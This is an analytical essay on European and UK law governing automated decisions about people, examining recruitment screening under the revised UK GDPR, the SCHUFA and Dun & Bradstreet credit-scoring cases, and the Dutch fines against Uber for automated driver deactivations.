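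That inference is hard to reconcile with the recruitment report. The survey relied on businesses' own reports, and most employers in the recruitment study also believed that a human was deciding. A business that wrongly classifies its system as decision support would not be counted in the 1%. The survey therefore measures how many businesses think they make automated decisions, which could be far fewer than the number that do.

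The impact assessment's evidence on checking has a similar problem. In government research on businesses that had adopted AI, 84% reported checking automated outputs, 67% reported significant checking and 2% reported no oversight. The ICO concludes that human oversight varies widely and is inconsistent. The research covered AI use of all kinds, much of which involves no decision about a person. The manager with the red, amber and green applicants could truthfully report checking outputs. The percentages are also of businesses, so they don't measure how many cases were checked, and a rejected applicant needs to know what happened in their own case.

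The ICO says people often do not know when an organisation uses automated decisions, what data it uses or how it reached the result. It adds that when such decisions go wrong, the consequences usually fall on them rather than on the organisation. In a 2024 government survey, 91% of UK adults had concerns about computers making important decisions about them without human input.

### The law since February 2026

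After leaving the European Union, the UK kept the GDPR, including Article 22, as a domestic law called the UK GDPR. Parliament replaced Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the change took effect on 5 February 2026 and does not apply to earlier decisions. She describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

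Under Article 22A, the new rules cover decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect, which normally includes rejection for a job, and that are made with "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Article 22B restricts the use of sensitive data. Article 22C sets out the safeguards, and Article 22D allows regulations to add to them.

| | Old Article 22 | Articles 22A to 22D |
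|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Ban, with exceptions | Permission, with safeguards |
| Permitted grounds | Contract, legal authorisation or explicit consent | Almost any lawful basis in the UK GDPR |
| Sensitive data | Extra restrictions | Ban, unless a special condition applies |
| Listed safeguards | Human intervention, a chance to express a view, a way to contest | The same three, plus information about the decision |

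The biggest change for employers is in the permitted grounds for automated decisions. Under the old rules they needed one of three exceptions, and many employers in the study relied on consent or contract. The ICO thinks neither is likely to be appropriate in most recruitment. An applicant who wants the job is hardly free to refuse consent, and there is not yet a contract to perform. Employers can now rely on their legitimate interests instead. They must show that they have a legitimate purpose, that the processing is necessary for it, and that the applicant's interests do not outweigh theirs.

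On paper, applicants also gain a safeguard, which is information about the decision. Article 22C requires a controller to give the affected person this information, let them make representations, provide human intervention on request, and let them contest the outcome. The old article did not list information among its safeguards. The ICO regards the new list as clarifying what the law already required, but many of the employers had assumed that a general privacy notice was enough.

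The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), part of the draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) under the new law, rules out that assumption. The employer must explain the particular decision, including how it was reached, and should at the same time tell the applicant how to challenge it. If employers did this, a rejected applicant would no longer need to guess. But the duty applies only where there was no meaningful human involvement, and the employer is the first to judge whether there was. An employer that overestimates its managers' involvement will send the same uninformative email as before.

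### What the draft guidance asks of a reviewer

The ICO calls review before a decision takes effect "human involvement" and review on request "human intervention".

The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) sets much the same test of meaningful involvement as the EU regulators' guidelines, and specifies that the reviewer should have enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks. The conditions apply to every decision. Spot checks are not enough, because the cases that nobody checks have had no human involvement. Human work on designing the system or setting its weights does not count either, because it happened before the applicant applied.

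A reviewer who intervenes after the decision should meet much the same conditions, and the employer should give them all the relevant data and original facts that the system used. The reviewer should also consider any new evidence from the applicant. The ICO wants organisations to record how they carried out each review and track the results, because frequent reversals may point to a fault in the system. The Dutch and Spanish data protection authorities have written similar tests for reviewers.

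The ICO uses "must" for legal requirements and "should" for good practice, as *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) mentions. A controller *must* ensure that a human reviews the decision and could change it, but the reviewer *should* have suitable training and access to the data. Because of this weakness in the wording, an employer could try to defend a review by an untrained manager who saw only the score, although it would struggle to show that the manager was in any position to change the decision.

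The deadline may also be too long for hiring. A controller must act on a request within one month, and can take two more if the request is complex. By then the employer may have finished interviewing or filled the job, so a reviewer who agreed that the applicant deserved an interview could have none left to offer. The draft contains no special deadline for recruitment.

None of this guidance appears to be final. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) reported in August that the ICO expected to publish the final version that summer. But on 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The draft will feed into a statutory code of practice, which the ICO must take into account when it enforces the law. Arnold & Porter do not expect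 the code to take effect until 2027. In the autumn, the ICO was still gathering evidence for the code about AI agents that act on people's behalf.

### Who has to act under the new law

The government wanted to make automated decisions easier, as part of a wider effort to support AI and economic growth, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK AI code to facilitate automated decision making*. Employers in the ICO's study reported faster hiring, better-performing candidates in the final rounds and new staff who stayed longer. These benefits are self-reported and describe only the people who got through. However, recruiters are under pressure, and applicants add to it when they use generative AI to send out more applications.

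Supporters of automation can also cite the regulator's research on public attitudes, in which participants accepted that automated decisions could make hiring fairer and more consistent. Participants were generally comfortable with software that filters CVs, but more wary of online behavioural tests. In *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process with the right safeguards* (2026), the ICO quotes Keith Rosser of the Better Hiring Institute, who welcomed the report but warned that AI could just as easily hinder fair hiring as help it.

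The best argument for the new law, to my mind the only one that answers the ICO's findings, is about honesty.

Under the old ban, an employer had good reason to call a manager's glance a decision, because admitting that software decided could have put it in breach of the law. An employer can now admit this, provided it tells applicants and offers them a reviewer. Nobody is likely to spend 22 weeks reading applications, so an openly automated decision with a working appeal may serve a rejected applicant better than a decision that is human in name only.

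Critics reply that a right to challenge leaves the work to people who do not know they have the right. Employers used to need an exception to the ban before software could reject anyone, but under the new law the rejection stands unless the applicant objects. Binns made this objection to review on request years before the Act, and the ICO's evidence supports it. Focus groups suggested that jobseekers do not always know how employers use automation, and the employers likely to be making automated decisions had mostly not put the safeguards in place.

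That evidence also counts against the old law. The ICO gathered nearly all of it while the ban was still in force, and the ban had not stopped employers from rejecting people automatically or made them tell applicants that they did so. Applicants' treatment may now depend more on enforcement than on which model Parliament chose. All 16 employers agreed to act on the ICO's recommendations, and the regulator has asked them for proof. The prospects look worse for individuals with complaints. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reported that in June 2026 critics compared the regulator's new way of sorting complaints to a "digital bin", accused it of ignoring thousands of data protection complaints and threatened it with legal action.

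### The European Union keeps its ban for now

EU law still starts from a ban, with three exceptions. The Digital Omnibus, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would let controllers use the exceptions even where a human could have decided. This could matter a great deal in recruitment. An employer that wants to use the contract exception must argue that automation is necessary, and the obvious objection is that people have always been able to read applications. The proposal would remove that objection. The EU would still be stricter than the UK, because an employer would need one of the three exceptions and could not simply rely on its legitimate interests.

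The member states dropped the change from their compromise draft in early 2026, and Article 22 keeps its 2018 wording until the EU institutions reach a deal.

Employers in the EU may face questions about their managers before then. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, has chosen automated recruitment decisions as the subject of its 2027 coordinated enforcement action. In *Automated Recruitment*, an analysis from 3 December 2026, Privacy Track expects the authorities to test whether human review is real, whatever an employer calls its tool.

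## Credit scores in Germany and Austria: which company owes the human reviewer

A rejected job applicant knows which employer to ask about the decision, but lending often involves two companies. A credit bureau computes a score, and a bank receives the score and refuses the loan. If the applicant asks the bank for a human reviewer, the bank can answer that an employee already made the decision, using the score as one piece of information. The bureau can answer that it doesn't lend money and so didn't refuse the loan. If the law accepts both answers, software may have decided the outcome, and the applicant has nobody to ask for a human review.

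SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit bureau, gave the second answer for years. SCHUFA holds data on about 68 million people, nearly the whole adult population, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations. Companies routinely check the credit of people who open a current account or sign a phone contract.

### The refused loan

In July 2018 a woman the courts call OQ applied to TeamBank for a €5,000 loan. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that SCHUFA sent the bank a score of 85.96%, which TeamBank classed as "significantly increased to high risk". The bank refused the loan. SCHUFA had no record of her missing a payment, and she had kept up with her mortgage.

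OQ asked SCHUFA to give her her data and erase entries she believed were wrong. According to the European Court of Justice's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions. The state's data protection commissioner sided with SCHUFA in 2020. OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the European Court of Justice whether computing the score was itself an automated decision.

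On 7 December 2023 the Court held that computing a score is automated decision-making under Article 22 of the GDPR if another company "draws strongly" on the score to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person scored.

The GDPR does not define "decision", and the Court read the word broadly enough to include the result of a credit calculation. Nobody disputed that the calculation was automated. To decide whether it affected people significantly, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden judges' finding that banks almost always refuse a consumer loan when the score is too low.

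The Court also reasoned that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave "a lacuna in legal protection". The applicant could not demand an explanation from the bureau, because the bureau would not count as having made an automated decision. The bank could not explain the score either, because it generally does not have the information.

A bureau whose scores have this effect therefore falls under the ban in Article 22 and needs one of its three exceptions. The European Court of Justice also held that a statute authorising such decisions must provide at least the same safeguards as the other two exceptions, including a human reviewer. The German statute on scoring regulated the use of scores but not their calculation. The Wiesbaden court therefore doubted that it was a valid exception, and without one SCHUFA would have been breaking the ban.

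Even after the ruling, a bank that automatically refuses everyone below a certain score may be making a second automated decision, for which it would have to provide its own human reviewer.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract. The credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her automatically and found her not creditworthy enough. Yet the information the bureau later gave CK showed that she had very good credit, according to the European Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The bureau explained its method by telling her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight.

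CK could hardly have written a useful request for review. Without an explanation, she could only write that she disagreed with an assessment that looked favourable in the document she had. If she had known the reason for her score, she could have sent relevant evidence, such as proof of identity if the bureau had confused her with a debtor of the same name, or proof of years of paid phone bills if it had marked her down for her address.

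The Court likewise held on 27 February 2025 that the main purpose of the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, under Article 15 of the GDPR, is to let people express their view and contest the outcome. They cannot do this effectively if they do not understand the reasons, so the GDPR gives them "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result in their case.

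The explanation must cover "the procedure and principles actually applied", in a way that lets the person understand which of their data the company used. The company must explain even a complex system, but sending a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. For a credit profile, the Court suggested that it could be enough to say how far a change in the personal data would have changed the result. As a hypothetical example, the bureau might tell an applicant that she would have passed if she had made two fewer credit applications that year.

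An explanation like that is easy to act on but hard to check. An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted CK to receive the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could test the bureau's account. The Court left most of that testing to regulators and judges. CK had noticed a contradiction only because the operator treated her as a bad risk. The Court did say that Dun & Bradstreet must explain the difference between the result it gave her and the one the operator acted on.

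Regulators and judges also settle disputes over trade secrets. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* describes an Austrian rule that generally denied people access to information if disclosure would endanger a company's trade secrets. The European Court of Justice rejected that general exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the competent authority or court, which weighs the interests in each case and may order full or partial disclosure.

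This takes the decision about secrecy away from the company that benefits from it, but the applicant may have to fight for years. CK won a final judgment against the bureau, Dun & Bradstreet, in October 2019. The city authority responsible for enforcing it refused, saying that the bureau had already told her enough, although the bureau had given her no further information since the judgment.

### How strongly a lender relied on the score

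The right to an explanation of a score depends on whether the lender drew strongly on it. Applicants therefore need evidence about the lender's internal process before they can get information from the bureau. The Court did not say how much reliance counts as "strongly", a term it took from the Wiesbaden judges' question. Elsewhere in the judgment it wrote that the score "plays a determining role", which sounds like a stricter test.

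One possible measure of a score's influence is how often a bank refuses applicants who score below a certain line. This rate may overstate the influence. Even if the bank refuses 95% of them, many may also have low incomes, and an employee who never saw the score might have refused most of them anyway. It would be more informative to know how often the bank lends to people with a low score but an otherwise strong file, though only the bank can count those cases.

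The test also creates a difficulty for bureaus, because a bureau may not yet know, when it calculates a score, which rules it has to follow. If it sent the same score to two banks and only one relied on it heavily, the calculation would be an automated decision in that bank's case and mere information in the other's.

PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* describes how German courts disagreed on the question of proof. The last row of the table shows how the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, ruled on it in October 2026.

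| Court | Date | What was enough to show that the score mattered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leipzig Regional Court | May 2024 | An abstract risk that it would be decisive | Ban on automated scoring of the claimant |
| Munich Higher Regional Court | February 2025 | Concrete evidence about the individual decision | Claim failed |
| Bamberg Regional Court | March 2025 | Commercial use of the score, plus letters from banks | Ban and €1,000 in damages |
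| Bayreuth Regional Court | April 2025 | SCHUFA's market position and paid use of the score, unless SCHUFA could rebut this | €3,000 in damages |
| Nuremberg Higher Regional Court | June 2025 | Concrete evidence about the individual decision | Claim failed |
| Federal Court of Justice | October 2026 | A score sent to a company, and an adverse decision soon afterwards | Four cases sent back |

The higher regional courts based one argument on banking law, which requires lenders to consider income, assets and other factors besides the score. In OLG Nürnberg (2025), the court also declined to make the bureau produce evidence, reasoning that the bureau knows no more about lenders' decisions than the applicant does. This argument is weaker, because a bureau has contracts with the companies that buy its scores and could require them to report how they use the scores, which an applicant cannot do.

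OQ's case returned to Wiesbaden, where the court ruled in late 2025. TeamBank had argued that the score was one factor among many, including income and existing debts. According to PPC Land, the judges still found the bank's reliance on the score sufficient. TeamBank requested a score for every application, from a model designed specifically for this type of loan and partly based on the bank's own record of defaults, which suggests that the score played more than a minor role in its decisions.

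On 21 October 2026, the Federal Court of Justice ruled in cases brought by four other people. The Higher Regional Court in Dresden had ordered SCHUFA to tell them more about their scores. Nicolas (2026) reports in *SCHUFA-Urteil* that the federal judges set those rulings aside because the GDPR does not require a bureau to explain every score it computes. To get an explanation, a claimant must in principle prove that the score was decisive for something with significant consequences, such as a refused contract. But at first the claimant only has to show that SCHUFA sent a company the score and that an adverse decision followed soon afterwards. Courts will then presume that the score was decisive. The journalist Hesse (2026) points out in *SCHUFA vor Gericht* that an outsider could often hardly prove more.

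The ruling spared SCHUFA from having to supply more information for the time being, and Nicolas's headline calls it a win for the data collectors. In the longer run, the presumption may help applicants more. According to *SCHUFA-Auskunft* (Schebitz, 2026), SCHUFA had already told the claimants which scores it had passed on in the previous twelve months. People can therefore get the first half of the proof from the bureau itself, and they already have the second half, the refusal. To rebut the presumption, a bureau will probably need evidence from its own customers.

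PayTechLaw advises lenders who want to avoid Article 22 to show that they assess the whole application and give the score only a supporting role, possibly with documented human involvement. This advice is reasonable if an employee really weighs the file. But if the employee only glances at it, as some of the hiring managers in the ICO's study did with low-scoring candidates, a court that accepted the paperwork would free both the bank and the credit bureau from their duties.

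### What a bureau must explain

SCHUFA's main objection to fuller explanations was that its weights came from decades of statistical work and that it would lose a competitive advantage by disclosing them. LG Bayreuth (2025) refers to a 2014 ruling by the Federal Court of Justice that supported SCHUFA's position by treating the algorithms and weights as trade secrets.

PPC Land reports that the Wiesbaden court let SCHUFA keep its formula, exact coefficients and comparison groups secret but required it to explain OQ's score. SCHUFA must tell her which data it used and why those data predict repayment, rank the factors by their influence on her score, and explain how changes in them would have altered it. It must also say whether data about her neighbourhood played a part. The court saw little reason for secrecy because SCHUFA had announced in April 2025 that people would soon be able to calculate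 their own scores.

The judgment required the data protection commissioner to act against SCHUFA but, as the chamber of commerce IHK Saarland notes, let the commissioner decide how. More than seven years after the refusal, OQ had won a better explanation, but the ruling did not require anyone to look at her loan application again.

The Federal Court of Justice also found that SCHUFA's 2023 replies to the four claimants would not be enough if the claimants proved their right to an explanation. The replies listed scores, rating levels, probabilities of repayment and the types of data used. The Dresden court must now decide how much more SCHUFA has to say.

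### What a bureau's reviewer can know

Suppose a bureau accurately scores 100 people at 86%, meaning that 86 of them would repay a loan and 14 would not. A bank may refuse all 100, because 14 defaults could cost it more than the interest from the other 86. A reviewer at the bureau who checked every file would find nothing wrong with any score, even though most of the refused applicants would have repaid. The score describes a group of similar people, and the reviewer has no data to tell which of them would repay.

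The credit bureau's reviewer can correct a record that lists somebody else's debt or shows a repaid loan as unpaid. But the reviewer can judge whether the applicant has a secure job or a good reason for an unusual credit history only if the applicant sends evidence and the bureau lets staff depart from the model. The bank's employee can ask for payslips and has the authority to lend despite a low score, but often does not know why the score is low.

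SCHUFA's older system used more than 250 criteria and produced six scores for different industries (Blasek, 2025). The new score, which BBVA's *The new SCHUFA score* dates to 17 March 2026, uses twelve criteria, each worth a set number of points. These include the age of the oldest credit card and the number of recent credit enquiries, but not income or savings, according to PwC Legal. This transparency makes it easier for people to see that a low score rests on a wrong entry, but someone whose entries are all correct has little on which to base a request for review.

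vzbv collected complaints about the new score from consumer advice centres between March and May 2026. One man had more than €300,000 in available funds and no debts, and received a score of 695 that he considered damaging. Another consumer asked SCHUFA to review a score and reported hearing only that it was correct and could not change. Somebody else wanted to correct the recorded age of a home address and would have had to pay for an official certificate. The advice centres pass on particularly striking cases, so nobody can tell from them how common such replies are. The refusal to change a correctly calculated score may also have been consistent treatment, since a bureau that raised scores for persistent complainants would make them less reliable for lenders and less fair to everybody else.

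Under that argument, the bank can still make an exception for one applicant without changing the score. Article 18 of the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive gives consumers a right to human intervention from the lender, including an explanation and a review of the decision, when the lender's credit assessment involves automated processing. The rule applies from 20 November 2026. It covers consumer credit, so it would not have helped CK with an ordinary phone contract.

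Germany has also written a new legal basis for scoring, section 37a of its Federal Data Protection Act, which vzbv says applies from November 2026. The section is meant to give bureaus the statutory exception that the old law may never have provided. The industry association Bitkom (2026) supported that aim but said in February that the draft still did not create legal certainty, and objected to its complete ban on using address data. vzbv welcomed the stronger transparency rights and asked how the law could provide effective hardship procedures, so that somebody considers a person's individual circumstances.

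## Uber drivers in Europe: accounts blocked with no reviewer, or with a symbolic one

Uber collects customer ratings, sets the rules and controls drivers' accounts, so it is clear which company a driver should ask for a human review. But the Dutch data protection authority found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software deactivated drivers' accounts with no human involved, and that Uber had not properly told drivers about it. In August 2026 the authority fined the company €824,990,000. In a separate Dutch case, Uber said its employees had examined drivers' files before it dismissed the drivers for alleged fraud, but an appeal court found that the employees' role was little more than symbolic.

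### How Uber deactivated accounts

Drivers get their rides through Uber's app, so a driver with a deactivated account earns nothing from the company. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, an official summary of the case, Uber's systems temporarily deactivated accounts for suspected fraud or for customer reviews that were too low. If the reviews stayed low, the deactivation became permanent.

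Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, gives two examples of suspected fraud that the systems flagged: taking unnecessary detours to inflate the fare, and accepting trips without intending to complete them. Both judgments depend on the driver's motive, as Michigan's fraud findings did. Location data can show that a driver took a longer route, but may not show that the passenger had asked to stop at a cash machine. The driver could explain the stop in one message, if someone with the power to unblock the account read it.

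Low ratings are harder to review because there may be no false fact to correct. A reviewer could still ask whether they came from a few bad nights or from passengers punishing the driver for an accent or for Uber's prices. The threat of deactivation also affects drivers who keep their accounts, and a reviewer who sees only deactivated accounts will miss them. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes research by Human Rights Watch in a dozen countries, where drivers said they had accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings.

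Review on request does little for a driver whose suspension is temporary. A data controller normally has a month to answer, and by then a driver suspended for three days has already lost three days' income. Only review before the suspension could prevent that loss. But a driver who really is cheating passengers could carry on while the case waited for a reviewer, so a company might want to block the account first and have somebody check it within hours. That seems a reasonable compromise if the check takes place and the company compensates drivers it wrongly blocked, although software would still make the first decision.

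Nobody has published the share of Uber's European deactivations that were mistaken. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, in which nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those said they were later cleared of wrongdoing. These are workers' own accounts from another legal system, and some platforms may have cleared people to avoid an argument. But even if the true error rate were only a quarter of the share who said they were cleared, it would exceed 6.25%, the rate above which the hypothetical reviewer described earlier does more good than harm.

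### The decision of August 2026

The Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, dated its decision 17 August 2026 and announced it four days later. CNIL, the French data protection regulator, cooperated on the case. According to its account, *Automated decisions* (2026), the Dutch authority classed the deactivations as automated decisions because of "the complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process". In recruitment, by contrast, there was some human involvement, and the UK regulator had to judge whether a manager's glance at a list of scores was enough to be meaningful.

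The decisions also met the other condition of Article 22, a legal or similarly significant effect, because drivers lost income. PPC Land quotes the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier: "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being." She was asking for prior review, which an appeal channel alone would not have provided.

The fine is the second largest under the GDPR, after the €1.2 billion that Ireland's regulator imposed on Meta in 2023. The authority based it on Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, about €44.5 billion. PPC Land calculates that the fine is 1.85% of that turnover, below the maximum of 4%.

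The authority also found that Uber had breached Article 13 of the GDPR by not sufficiently informing drivers about the automated decisions. PPC Land reads this to mean that a message telling a driver the account is inactive is not enough. The driver also needs meaningful information about how the system reaches its decisions and what the consequences are.

IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026), a commentary on the decision, connects the two findings by noting that drivers who did not know software had made the decision could not meaningfully contest it. Each failure made the other worse. A competent employee's review of every case would have given drivers a human judgment even if they knew nothing about the software. If Uber had skipped that review but explained the automated decision and offered a reviewer, drivers could at least have asked for one. Without either, drivers lost their accounts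 and had no particular reason to suspect that Uber had broken Article 22. Uber knew that no human had taken part, but it stood to gain if nobody complained.

Many people in the Netherlands have never heard of this right. In a survey that the Dutch authority published in April 2026, almost 40% of residents were unaware that they could ask for a human to step in, according to PPC Land.

PPC Land also argues that the Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus might have made it easier for Uber to claim that its contracts with drivers required automation. Uber would still have had to give drivers a reviewer on request and information about the decision, so the proposal would not have changed the second finding.

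### From 171 French drivers to Amsterdam

The case began when French drivers sought data from Uber about themselves and the algorithmic decisions that affected their work, with help from PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group. In all, 171 drivers took their complaints to the Ligue des droits de l'Homme (LDH), a French human rights organisation. Article 80 of the GDPR allows such a non-profit to complain to a regulator on behalf of people who authorise it.

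The LDH complained to the CNIL in 2020 and added to the complaint in 2021. The complaint covered the deactivations, the information Uber gave drivers, and its transfers of their data outside the European Union. Under the GDPR, the regulator in the country of a company's main establishment leads cross-border cases. Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, so the CNIL sent the complaint to the Dutch authority, which began investigating in April 2021, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing.

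A driver acting alone would have struggled at nearly every step. One blocked account could be due to an isolated mistake, a manager's decision or a rule applied to everybody, and the driver sees the same screen in each case. An organisation with 171 accounts to compare can look for a pattern. It can also pay for legal help, deal with a foreign regulator and continue a case after individual drivers have found other work. A collective complaint partly answers Binns's objection to review on request, because an organisation can act for drivers who lack the means to challenge a decision themselves.

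The complaint led to a first fine in December 2023, when the Dutch data protection authority (DPA) fined Uber €10 million. Digital Watch's *Dutch DPA fines Uber €10 million for privacy violations* explains that Uber had not said in detail how long it kept drivers' data or named the countries outside the European Economic Area with which it shared them. Uber had also made it unnecessarily complicated for drivers to get access to their own data. Drivers need the record of a trip to contest an accusation of fraud, so these obstacles made it harder for them to act alone, even before they could argue against the decision.

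According to the Dutch authority's announcement, *Uber fined €10 million for infringement of privacy regulations*, Uber had about 120,000 drivers in Europe at the time of the infringements. The authority noted that Uber had since made improvements. Uber objected to the fine, and the dispute was still unresolved in August 2026.

In July 2024 the same complaint led to a fine of €290 million for sending drivers' data to the United States, which Uber is also contesting. The three fines resulting from the complaint total about €1.125 billion. The authority ruled last on the automated deactivations, which had cost drivers their income. That ruling came six years after the LDH first complained and up to eight years after the earliest deactivations in the case.

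The fine also gave the drivers no review of their own cases. They receive none of the money, and a fine does not restore an account or establish whether a driver took a detour in 2019. PersonalData.io is preparing a class action to seek compensation. Future drivers have benefited more clearly, since the European Data Protection Board reports that Uber has stopped the violations. They ended in 2022, well before the authority issued any of these fines. The investigation may have led Uber to change its procedures, but Uber could have had other reasons.

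### Uber's defence and the 126 drivers

Uber rejects both the decision and the size of the fine. It told the Associated Press in a statement that the authority had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago", and that Uber's current safeguards included human review and a chance for drivers to appeal (ABC News, *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts*, 2026).

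Uber also disputes what happened at the time. It told Reuters that it usually suspended drivers suspected of fraud only briefly and did not permanently deactivate them without human review. The Dutch authority found that software had sometimes permanently deactivated drivers with low ratings, but Uber says it never automated a permanent deactivation. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, reports Uber's position slightly differently, saying that it "no longer" permanently deactivated accounts through automated systems alone. That could imply that it once did, but the wording is a journalist's paraphrase, so it is weak evidence.

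Uber's most quoted figure is the 126 drivers in Europe it says it deactivated in 2021 because of low customer ratings. Uber gave the figure to Reuters for Sterling's article, and IO+ and The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* both repeat it. Uber offered it as one reason for calling the fine disproportionate.

The 126 drivers were about one in 950 of the 120,000, and the fine would come to roughly €6.5 million for each of them, a comparison that suits Uber. But the count of 126 covers only one year of a period that ran from 2018 to 2022. It also leaves out all the drivers the systems suspended for suspected fraud, which is the problem that started the French complaint. The authority has not published its own count of affected drivers, so nobody outside the case can say whether the total was in the hundreds or many thousands.

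Uber can argue both that humans made every permanent decision and that, even if software made them, only 126 drivers were affected. But the figure doesn't show that a human was involved. If humans made every permanent decision, as Uber says, the number of drivers dismissed automatically is zero, not 126. If software made those decisions, the figure is an admission that Uber dismissed drivers automatically in 2021.

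Uber has appealed, and in October 2026 the European Data Protection Board noted that no court had issued a final decision. The Next Web expects the appeal to test the disagreement over permanent deactivations. Courts often reduce or annul large GDPR fines. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis that found courts had annulled, or companies were challenging, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in fines announced by then. A court could reduce Uber's fine for being too high even if Uber did not show that anybody had reviewed the drivers' accounts.

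### Two courts and the same employees

Before the fine, Dutch judges had considered in a separate case whether drivers had a meaningful review when Uber permanently dismissed them for alleged fraud. The fine does not settle that question. The table shows the judges' finding beside the authority's.

| Type of deactivation | Finding | Uber's position |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary, suspected fraud | No human involvement (Dutch authority, 2026) | Usually brief |
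| Temporary, low ratings | No human involvement (Dutch authority, 2026) | Old policies, ended years ago |
| Permanent, low ratings | Software sometimes decided alone (Dutch authority, 2026) | Never automated |
| Permanent, alleged fraud | Human part little more than symbolic (Amsterdam Court of Appeal, 2023) | Always reviewed by a human |

The case concerned drivers from the United Kingdom and Portugal. Uber had accused them in general terms, for example of irregular trips or of using software to manipulate the app, without giving them the evidence. The drivers wanted information about the decisions. Their right to an explanation of the system's logic depended on whether the decisions were automated.

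In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court relied mainly on Uber's description of its procedure. Uber said that software looked for signs of fraud, specialist employees then investigated, and two of them had to agree before it dismissed a driver. The judges thought the drivers had not done enough to refute this account. According to a summary by the compliance company ComplyCloud, the court found that Uber's anti-fraud process was not automated decision-making because humans intervened.

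The drivers seem to have had no way to refute it, because they had never met the employees and did not know what was on the employees' screens. Credit applicants in Germany faced much the same difficulty when courts asked them to prove how a bank had used a score.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion in April 2023. It wanted evidence that people had really examined these drivers' cases, and a description of the usual procedure was not enough. The employees had made the decisions remotely, from an office in Kraków, Poland, and nobody had given the drivers a chance to be heard. Uber had not made clear what qualifications or knowledge the employees had. The court held that human involvement was little more than symbolic, so Article 22 applied, and it ordered Uber to give the drivers information about how it had reached the decisions.

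The two courts differed over what Uber had to show. The first court accepted a plausible account of a human procedure unless the drivers could contradict it. The appeal court held the gaps in Uber's evidence against the company, without ruling that the drivers were innocent of fraud or that the employees had never opened a file. The appeal court's approach seems better, because Uber can call the employees as witnesses and produce their notes, and a dismissed driver cannot.

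Uber's two-person rule may protect drivers less than its description suggests. Suppose each employee fails to notice half of all mistaken accusations. If their errors are independent, both will miss only a quarter, so requiring agreement would spare three in four wrongly accused drivers. But if they look at the same data, follow the same instructions and never speak to the driver, they will tend to miss the same mistakes. In the worst case, the second employee catches nothing the first missed, and half of the wrong accusations still succeed. Calling the driver might prevent more mistakes than requiring a second employee to agree, because the driver could supply a fact that neither employee had.

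In related rulings on Uber and its rival Ola, the Court of Appeal also treated assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers and scoring their probability of fraud as automated decisions. The rulings give drivers a claim to information well before a company dismisses them. With so many decisions covered, reviewing each one in advance looks impractical, since no employee could approve every ride an app assigns.

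### Human decisions under the Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, requires more human involvement in decisions about drivers, couriers and others who work through apps, a group of about 43 million people in the EU. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. The Directive also makes it easier for people who are self-employed only on paper to claim employee status, but its rules on human review cover the genuinely self-employed too.

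Article 10 of the Directive requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. This appears to rule out even the brief automatic blocks that Uber defends. Platforms must also have enough staff to oversee their automated systems, and those staff must have the competence, training and authority to override decisions. Platforms may not dismiss or discipline them for using that authority. Without this protection, staff who expect trouble for disagreeing with the software would have a good reason to approve whatever it recommends.

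Article 11 requires the platform to provide a contact person who can discuss and clarify a decision. If the platform suspends or terminates an account, it must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. The worker can then ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to send a substantiated written reply. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it, or offer compensation if correction is impossible.

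These rights cover decisions that an automated system takes *or supports*. The drivers in Amsterdam had to argue about the role of Uber's employees in Kraków before they could get an explanation. Under the Directive, a platform would have to give a driver reasons and a review even if its employees had done their work properly, so the driver would no longer need to find out how much of the decision was automated.

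A platform could still employ people to rubber-stamp suspensions. The rules on competence and authority give a court grounds to reject that, but someone would need evidence of how the employees worked. The written reasons may help, because if 500 drivers find that they were given identical paragraphs, they can take them to a union or a regulator. The Directive also requires platforms to give workers a private channel to communicate with each other, which should make it easier to organise complaints like the one the French drivers made through the LDH.

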